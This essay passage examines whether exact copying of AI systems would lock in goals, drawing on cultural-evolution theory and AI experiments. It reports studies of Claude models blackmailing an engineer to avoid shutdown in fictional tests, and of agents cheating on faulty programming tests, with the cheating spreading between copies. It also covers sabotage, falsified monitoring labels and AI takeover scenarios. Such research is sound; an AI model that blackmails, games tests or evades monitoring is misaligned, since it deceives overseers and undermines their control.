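If s is 0, the starting text doesn't affect the prediction. An attractor's strength is defined as 1 − s, and its position as I/(1 − s), the score that the line predicts will stay the same. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The attractor then has a strength of 0.8 and a position of 0.5. A text that starts at −1 should reach 0.2 after 50 steps and 0.44 after 100, while one that starts at 1 should fall to 0.6 and then 0.52.

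Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, a difference of 0.22 to 0.42. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length, by 0.24 to 0.47. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero with every model. The change in length depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tending to lengthen them.

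In a further test, the researchers asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length. This is roughly what Griffiths and Kalish's model would predict, since a learner with less evidence relies more on her prior.

The measure captures how completely a chain loses its starting point, but not how close together the chains end up. With two of the models, the final positivity scores formed two separate clusters, much like the camps in Henrich and Boyd's model of farm contracts, so a single position doesn't describe either cluster.

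The experiment shows that a text can change as copies of a model rewrite it in turn, even when the copies have identical weights. The weights influence how the text tends to change. Developers partly control this, because training a model to follow instructions also seemed to strengthen the tendency for texts to become less toxic.

Nobody asked these models to reproduce a text exactly, which a computer could have done by copying the file. The results matter for text that a model has to compose, such as notes for its successor or the briefing a stored judge would need before hearing a new case.

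Exact reproduction wasn't always easy for these models either. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), Llama 3 70B received a list of invented words, such as "watopo", for groups of coloured shapes. It picked the right word 97% of the time, but scored only 45% when it had to write the word itself, even though it still had the list. Passing the languages on to new instances made them easier for the model to learn, but could leave them with too few distinct words to tell the shapes apart. More recent models would probably copy such a list better.

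### Models trained on other models' text

When a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, its weights change, so results from this training are not direct evidence about exact copying. The process is more like a child learning to speak from her parents. Repeating it can cause *model collapse*, in which the models' output gradually loses its variety.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether theories of human cultural evolution could predict what disappears first when models train on model-written text. They trained a small language model on 50,000 passages of ordinary text and had it write 50,000 more. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on those passages and wrote the next set. They continued for ten generations, using two models and running each chain five times. Every generation in a chain started from the same original model,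 so every learner began with the same expectations, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem.

The language became more regular in English, German and Turkish. In a set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. By the third generation "wrung" was giving way to "wringed", while the much more common "went" mostly survived. The rarest quarter of English sentence patterns kept 32% of its variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend heavily on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four generations on average, and basic grammatical patterns lasted nearly nine.

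Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. In chains that began with ordinary text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In chains that began with artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The gap between the two kinds of chain shrank from 0.11 to 0.02.

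The researchers think this is consistent with convergence to the model's prior. That is plausible, but scores in the ordinary-text chains were still falling in the last few generations, so those chains may not have settled. Two bodies of text can also have the same score without being much alike.

Selecting passages by quality could prevent some of the change. In one version, another model judged how well each passage communicated its content, and only the best 70% went into the next generation's training. After ten generations, the score for sentence structure was 0.48, compared with 0.33 when a random 70% was kept, which was about the same as keeping everything. Even with the quality filter, the share of regular verbs rose from 62% to 71%.

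Developers can also add new text to the old instead of replacing it, which prevented collapse in research cited by Guo and colleagues. Later generations of models can then go back to the original text, as readers of a fixed text can.

These chains passed on grammar rather than goals, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a part of a model's goals that it had learned from a few unusual examples. That part might disappear, as "wrung" did, or a good filter might protect it.

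### One specification, several readers

Developers can also write down how a model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does in its constitution. A later model could receive the same document but apply it differently. As *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out, two models may disagree about whether a principle applies to a case, or agree that it applies but disagree about which response it favours.

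*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how often such disagreements arise. Three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of them, OpenAI's o3 with 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each judgment was a yes or no, two models agreed on about 72% of the responses, against 52% by chance.

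The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than carelessness. For example, o3 objected that an educational answer about lenders' algorithms lacked an explicit warning about financial advice. The models also disagreed about whether deliberately leaving out some information violates a rule about being factual.

Broad principles can be especially hard to apply consistently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 rules from a constitution. One rule concerned whether a response showed a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". At least one model dissented on it in more than 85% of scenarios, though most of the models may often have agreed.

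Models can still disagree about how to apply a text when its wording is more detailed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes 191 disagreements that remained when Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified conversations under the same detailed constitution. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different provisions, and a human could choose between them only by using her own view of how suspicious to be of the user. When the researchers told the models how cautious to be, the models disagreed about what "high" or "moderate" caution required.

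Some disagreements came from poor reading of the text. When the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, it was stricter 93% of the time, often because it reacted to an alarming word and ignored the exceptions that followed. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they will still have to resolve ambiguous cases using assumptions the text doesn't supply.

All these comparisons involve models with different weights. They support the argument for copying the reader along with the text.

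### Teaching a model its constitution

Training can also shape how a new model reads its constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this after earlier Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail him.

The team's explanation resembles Griffiths and Kalish's account of learners with little evidence. Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and gave it little guidance for situations where it had to act on its own, so it relied on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, which probably included a lot of science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was continuing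 a story about another AI.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail test, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training with rewards.

Training a model on examples of good conduct worked less well when the examples didn't explain the reasons for it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma brought the rate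 close to zero with far less text, although these conversations looked quite different from the tests.

The advice conversations also improved behaviour in a broader assessment. Examples that closely resembled the tests raised test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who looked only at those scores could have concluded that the new model had acquired the intended values when it had mostly learned how to behave in one kind of situation.

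The team also worried that a model might recite the constitution without following it, as someone can recite a Sanskrit verse without understanding it. Models that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than the words. But their answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what "Claude" believes or what "you" believe.

Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, later gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods generalize further than others, but they tested a limited set of situations, and training on the documents and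 stories still left a blackmail rate of 19%. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI.

These results concern new training, so they are evidence about how a goal first enters a model or passes to a successor with different weights. MacAskill's "perfect transmission" between generations would require developers to instill or pass on goals almost without error, which they currently can't do.

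### Cheating that spreads between copies

Copies of a model can also influence one another while they are running. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and every correct solution failed it. An agent could submit honest code that failed, or report the fault. It could also cheat, for instance by writing code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. The instructions explicitly forbade this.

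In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

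All these agents ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same weights and the same rule, but they had seen different things. Exact copying of both the rule and the model therefore didn't make them behave the same way. The copies shared a disposition to cheat in some circumstances and not in others.

Neighbouring agents could have behaved alike for other reasons, but Vaid also ran experiments that changed only what an agent saw. In one, the record of teammates' work contained either no cheats or one cheat that the system had labelled "accepted". The accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the rate from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

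When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This was not conformity in the technical sense, because a conformist would have followed the other five. The agents may instead have been copying what worked, since only the cheat passed the faulty test. Vaid also suggests that the agents took acceptance as permission, and their written reasoning often mentioned it. If so, the rule's apparent meaning changed even though its wording stayed the same.

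This could happen without the agents copying one another's code. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The method of getting past the test was passed on very faithfully, even though a line-by-line comparison of the programs would show inaccurate copying.

Identical copies also have the same weaknesses. If 96% of copies cheat after seeing one cheat accepted, a majority vote among copies that have all seen it will favour cheating.

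Other results are more encouraging for keeping a system's conduct stable. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier conversation, which the agent could still see, and a restart removed it. This supports the proposal to reset AI systems often, although a system's notes could still pass some of the change to its successor.

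Warnings from honest agents also helped. With one cheater among six teammates, a single warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Copying each model's weights would preserve Opus 5.5's resistance and GPT-5.6 Luna's weakness equally reliably. The resistance may be limited to certain tasks, however, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

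### Models that nobody built to be stable

This is limited evidence about an AGI designed to keep one goal for a very long time. Today's developers want models to respond to what they read. A model that can pick up a useful method from a colleague's code is valuable, but GPT-5.6 Luna used much the same ability to pick up a forbidden one. An institution that cared most about stability could train its systems to ignore such examples, or prevent them from seeing one another's work.

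The experiments also lacked most of the safeguards such an institution would use. No model in the telephone chains could look back at the first text, and no stored original reviewed the agents' decisions. Vaid's results with fresh agents and repeated warnings suggest that even simple measures can make a large difference.

Many of the models were small or are now old. The telephone experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and Guo and colleagues used models with about seven billion weights. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. The studies measured things like rudeness, verb forms, conduct in fictional dilemmas and cheating on programming tests, but none measured whether a system kept a long-term goal.

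More capable systems should misread fewer instructions, but they may not be easier to keep stable, because developers may find it harder to see what these systems are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods might also help developers judge whether a new model still has the old one's goals.

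## Whether exact copying would produce lock-in without precedent

Suppose that developers learn to give an AI system exactly the goal they intend, and can then copy the system as reliably as any other file. It might seem to follow that its goal could outlast every human tradition. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Traditions have changed largely because people transmitted them imperfectly.
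2. Computers can copy an AI system's goal without error.
3. Exact copies will apply the goal in the same way.
4. Nothing else will displace it.

Neither Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman nor MacAskill makes the argument in quite this form. They defend error-free copying, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that a system may apply its goal differently as it learns. Much of their case is about how a powerful institution could hold off its rivals. They think people have always corrupted information in passing it on, but their case doesn't depend on this being the main reason traditions changed.

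### Why past values changed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons why past governments did not last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies, and internal rebellion. Copying errors are not on the list, though they don't claim it is complete. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, not because its supporters had garbled its ideology. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Agriculture led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it.

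Succession is the closest of these to a failure of transmission, since new leaders may not share the old ones' views. The economist Bryan Caplan considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a change in a regime's ideology and the regime's fall can each happen without the other.

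Governments differ from folktales, but people's values may also change for reasons unrelated to copying. Rigoli (2025) proposes in *Cultural Incentive Learning* that when the structure of a society changes, people learn new values from what now brings rewards, while imitation pulls them back toward the old ones. If so, better imitation would slow the change without removing its cause. The Dorzé seers fit this pattern. After the revolution, they came to blame different taboos because their clients would no longer accept some of the old diagnoses, not because anyone had misremembered them.

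On the copying account, imperfect transmission is one of several causes of change. On the attraction account, it also helped traditions survive, because people who altered what they had heard often restored a familiar form. Past instability is therefore a poor guide to how much stability exact copying would add. Some traditions changed for reasons that better copying would not have affected, and others lasted without better copying.

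A defender can give up this premise without weakening the argument much. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. On this view, lock-in depends on whether the causes of change will stop, and he thinks several could. Leaders might no longer have to die, inventions would become rarer once society had discovered most of what it could, and a power that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that nothing else will displace the goal.

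### What removing errors does

Diseases evolve because errors in copying DNA or RNA produce new variants, some of which spread better than others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction would make it very hard for anything like a virus to evolve by accident in a civilisation of AI systems. Some variation would remain, because the systems would work in different settings and have different histories. Their argument is about self-replicating bugs, but the same reasoning should apply to goals, so selection would have few variants to act on among exact copies of one system.

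Exact copying would also prevent lucky improvements. In Henrich and Boyd's model of canoe-making, skill increases because a few learners happen to do better than the person they copied. An institution that relied on exact copies would have to design each improvement, then check that the improved system still had the old goal.

Removing random errors does not remove change that tends in one direction, as a toy model shows. Let x be the distance between a system's goal and an attractor, which might be the interpretation that present circumstances make most natural. In each step, the goal moves a fraction b of the way to the attractor, and a random error of typical size s pushes it one way or the other:

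x′ = (1 − b)x + random error

| Pull toward the attractor (b) | Random error (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | The goal wanders. Its typical distance from where it started reaches 1.0 after 100 steps and keeps growing. |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | On average, half of the distance to the attractor is gone after 69 steps. The random spread levels off at about 0.7. |
| 0.01 | 0 | Half of the distance is gone after 69 steps, and 99% after about 460. |
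| 0 | 0 | Nothing moves. |

The wandering grows slowly because random errors partly cancel out. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 typically add up to 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. The 69 steps come from 0.99⁶⁹, which is almost exactly one half.

If traditions changed mainly through copying errors, history resembles the first row and exact copying resembles the last. If history was more like the second row, removing the errors leads to the third. The goal then approaches the attractor just as fast as before and ends up closer to it, because no errors scatter it.

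The numbers are only illustrative, since the experiments on today's models don't measure b or s for a long-term goal. But even a small b can have a large effect. Acerbi and de Courson (2025) reach a similar conclusion about people in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*. In their models, even weak preferences determine where a culture settles if they are stable and point in one direction, as long as social influences have no direction of their own.

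How quickly such a change matters depends on how long each step takes. With b at 0.0001, a goal needs about 6,900 steps to lose half of its distance to the attractor. That takes more than 170,000 years if each step is a human generation of 25 years, but about 19 years if each step is a daily update to an AI system by itself. More frequent updates could therefore undo some of the stability that a system gains from better copying.

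An institution could prevent the small shifts from adding up by reloading the original, as it would with a stored judge. If b is 0.01 and the institution reloads the original after every ten steps, the goal never gets more than about 10% of the way to the attractor, however long the institution lasts. Human traditions have nothing quite like this, because going back to an old text doesn't bring back the readers it was written for.

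### Text or interpreter, static or changing world

Reloading restores the original system but not the world it came from. Surroundings can influence a tradition. In *Cultural Attractors*, Claidière and Sperber (2024) give the example that whether a language has separate words for blue and green may depend partly on how much ultraviolet light reaches its speakers and whether they live near a large body of water. An exact copy of an AI model keeps its psychological factors of attraction, because its expectations are in its weights, but does not include the environmental factors. Claidière and Sperber do not apply their theory to AI, so this is an extension of their view.

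What remains free to change depends both on what developers copy and on whether the world changes:

| | Static world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Developers copy only the text | The wording stays the same, but new readers may bring different expectations to it. | The wording stays the same, while both the readers and the cases change. |
| Developers copy the interpreter | The reader and the cases stay the same, so nothing obvious is left to change the reading. | The reader starts out the same each time, but unfamiliar cases may lead it to new conclusions. |

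An institution might have the goal of keeping a river clean. If developers pass on only those words, one AI system may take "clean" to mean safe to drink, and a successor with different training may take it to mean free of anything people have added. The interpretation can change without any change in the river. If every successor has the same training, the interpretation should be stable, though it may not be what the founders meant. If developers instead copy the original AI system, the copies will judge familiar kinds of pollution as it did.

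Then someone builds factories that release warm but pure water. A new reader who learned about rivers after the factories opened may regard warm water as normal. The original interpreter has never considered whether warmth makes a river unclean. It will apply its old expectations, but like the judge who had to be told about traps, it may answer differently depending on how it is briefed.

Reloading does make an important difference in a changing world, because a reloaded interpreter's conduct should respond to current conditions without keeping the effects of earlier ones. If the factories closed, a freshly loaded original would go back to its earlier judgments because it would retain nothing from the intervening years, but people who had grown up beside a warm river might not. This is an inference from how reloading works, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't draw it.

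A commenter on *value drift threat models*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause value drift. The commenter thinks even aligned AI systems would face this risk until they were smart enough to anticipate it, because they would have to extend their values to strange situations that they had not considered while still in a familiar one. Vaid's agents show on a small scale how much circumstances can matter. They had identical weights but cheated at very different rates depending on what they had seen.

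Human surroundings have rarely stayed the same for long. *Culture without copying or selection* argues that culture keeps changing, even if attraction is common, because many factors usually act on a tradition at once, their mix varies over time, and their effects depend partly on chance. In the toy model, the attractor would keep moving.

But an AI system with enough influence could keep some of its surroundings from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a model in which developers' values exert a constant pull on the norms of the people who use an AI. This pull makes subcultures less distinctive, even if people influence one another only weakly, and it could also slow the evolution of society's norms as a whole. The fixed values would then be an environmental factor of attraction for people, although the paper does not use that term. If people's norms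 stopped changing, the AI would meet fewer unfamiliar cases, and its environment could gradually become more static without anyone having planned it.

### Competition between exact copies

Exact copying can make each goal more stable while also making it easier for one goal to displace the others. In Henrich and Boyd's equation, a 20% error rate kept a trait with a 1% advantage from spreading much beyond half of the population. Without errors, the same trait spreads to the whole population.

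Even if two AI systems copy themselves perfectly, control of most resources can pass from one system's goal to the other's. One system might devote all its resources to growth while the other spends some of its resources on protecting forests, and so falls another 1% behind each year. If the growth-seeking system starts with a thousandth of their combined resources, it will hold half of them after about 690 years and 99.9% after about 1,390, although neither system's goal has changed.

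In the best-known objection of this kind, the economist Robin Hanson (2022, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*) complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or competition in a stable world could favour whichever values compete best. Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough for a takeover, because immortal beings can compete with one another. He also thinks immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change, and computer software "consistently rots".

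These comparisons are only partly convincing. Firms and nations keep replacing their people and can't bring back their founders, whereas an AI system could be reloaded from a saved copy. Software often stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though the file is intact. This is a real danger for an old AI system, but an institution could reduce it by maintaining or simulating the original machines.

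Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* predicts that selection would be much stronger among digital minds than among people today. If regulation allowed it, people could make new minds faster than the economy grew, so wages would soon fall to subsistence, and poverty and war could eliminate minds as easily as they once killed our ancestors. Hanson also sees no reason their cultures would drift much less than ours if they inherit our habits, such as celebrating campaigners for cultural change. An institution that kept reloading its systems could probably suppress that drift, but it would still have to survive the competition.

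In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) argues that evolution favours whatever leads to the most descendants in the long run, and he expected our descendants eventually to know that this was what they valued. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, where he suggests that the conscious mind works rather like a press secretary, so the values it professes are designed more to make a good impression than to guide decisions. If something similar happened to AI systems, competition could change what they pursued while they went on professing the old goal.

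The rise of farming shows that competition can overturn a way of life even if parents teach it to their children perfectly. Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, but no one was in a position to choose.

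Assadi calls a future of this kind "evolutionary" and identifies three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition would prevail without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of them comes about. Suppose each has a 50% chance of not coming about, given that the ones before it haven't. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Assadi does not endorse any particular figure, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future.

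MacAskill expects the world to become more stable once technological progress ends, because no new inventions would upset the existing order. Assadi points out that selection would also have more time to work. Technology now changes so fast that a practice may stop being useful before it has spread everywhere, but without new inventions, the same practices could remain advantageous indefinitely.

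Both effects are plausible, so the outcome depends largely on whether anyone has brought competition under control by then. If nobody has, the world may settle on whatever competes best. That would still count as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, because far fewer outcomes would remain likely. But even if an institution had copied its goal perfectly, its founders would have had little influence over which goal prevailed.

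### Holding off rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could stop such competition. It could run loyal AI systems that far outnumbered both people and disloyal systems, and use them to watch anyone who might become a threat. In 2022 they estimated that renting computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's cost roughly $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. The institution would mainly have to prevent others from acquiring powerful weapons or escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since one successful hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

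This answers Hanson only if somebody gains such power. He doubts that anyone will, because he is sceptical that any single AI will improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. MacAskill thinks that even a small lead could grow into a decisive one if AI sped up its own development. Exact copying doesn't help settle this question, because every competitor could use it.

Goals might also make little difference to which AI systems win. A system that wants to protect forests has almost as much reason to gather resources as one that wants only to grow, and it could use them to protect forests once it was safe, though the forests may be gone by then. In a talk about such trade-offs, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering could lose to "locust-like" values that maximise growth and power for their own sake, even if people had solved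 the technical problem of aligning AI.

Separate powers might not need a world government if they could make promises they were unable to break. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that advanced AI could make indefinitely binding commitments possible. Such commitments might provide the coordination that Assadi describes. A strong advantage for defenders would also help, because a slow-growing civilisation could then keep its territory next to a fast-growing one. MacAskill suggests that whole star systems might be easy to defend. On Earth such advantages have been temporary, and attackers eventually overcame both castles and trenches.

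### Where reflection might lead

An institution without rivals could still change its goal by reflecting on it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think reflection might lead all institutions to behave in much the same way. If it did, every starting goal in the toy model would have the same attractor, and b would be greater than zero for any institution that kept reflecting.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that full agreement is unlikely. People today agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and most people have done very little moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. The paper treats reflection as at least partly a random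 walk, as in the toy model when b is zero and s is not.

Some historical evidence suggests that moral views converge. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that this supports the existence of moral facts. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* considers explanations of the same trend that don't require moral facts, and Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several of their own. For example, industrial societies with liberal values may do better economically, and people often adopt the views of those with power over them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

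Sperber's school would call these causes environmental factors of attraction. They might not persist after AGI arrives, because an economy that no longer needed human labour might not reward the same values. Past agreement would then be weak evidence of where reflection leads.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral facts would guarantee convergence even if they exist. People might learn the moral truth and not care, or avoid learning it because they expected that living by it would be too hard. If there are no moral facts, people with different starting points have even less reason to converge. For example, two people might agree that only happiness matters but disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

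Exact copying makes agreement harder to interpret. If a thousand copies of one AI system consider the same arguments and reach the same conclusion, they may agree only because they started with the same weights. Agreement between systems with very different origins would be better evidence that reflection leads to the same conclusion from different starting points.

How much the original goal matters also depends on whether reflection leads different goals to the same end. If it does, copying the original goal perfectly makes no lasting difference unless the institution refuses to reflect. If reflection leads goals further apart, even small differences between the founders' goals could have enormous consequences, and a perfect copy would preserve those differences.

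### Unprecedented in what way?

A goal that lasted 100,000 years would not have lasted as long as the standard form of the Acheulean hand-axe, a prehistoric stone tool. *Culture without copying or selection* mentions that this form stayed the same for hundreds of thousands of years. The tool's makers had no error correction, and copying errors of up to 3%, like those in the hand-axe experiment, could have changed its size several-fold over 10,000 generations, or about 250,000 years. Something other than accurate copying must therefore have kept the tools within bounds, perhaps the way stone breaks or a preference for axes that worked well.

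The comparison has limits, because "the same form" here means the same general shape. Nobody can tell from hand-axes whether their makers' beliefs about them also lasted. A detailed constitution that AI systems applied in the same way for 100,000 years would be far more surprising than a tool that kept its general shape for that long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider lock-in feasible for millions of years, which would be longer than even the hand-axe lasted.

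Exact copying could make a bigger difference to the range of goals that can last. Attraction preserves only forms that minds and surroundings favour, and few other shapes may have worked as well for the toolmakers. A computer can preserve a goal that hardly anyone would find natural and that nobody would reinvent if it were lost. This is not entirely new either, since brahmins have preserved the exact sounds of the Rigveda for about 3,000 years, and conformity can keep a harmful custom going. But the brahmins' methods did not preserve the verses' meaning, and no tradition has kept both a complicated goal and the original mind that interpreted it.

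Computers can probably store a much wider range of goals than could last in practice. Agents with some goals would lose to faster-growing rivals, and agents with other goals might abandon them after reflection. For instance, a goal that required its followers to avoid both growth and self-defence could be stored perfectly and still disappear unless somebody else protected those followers.

Copying a goal also does not by itself extend its reach. An archive can preserve a constitution that nobody obeys. Past regimes always had outsiders who could invade them or set a different example, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about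 whether one will form.

If somebody gained power over the whole world, exact copying could help them keep it. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and making every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy of Stalin would pursue its own happiness, so the copies might soon fight one another.
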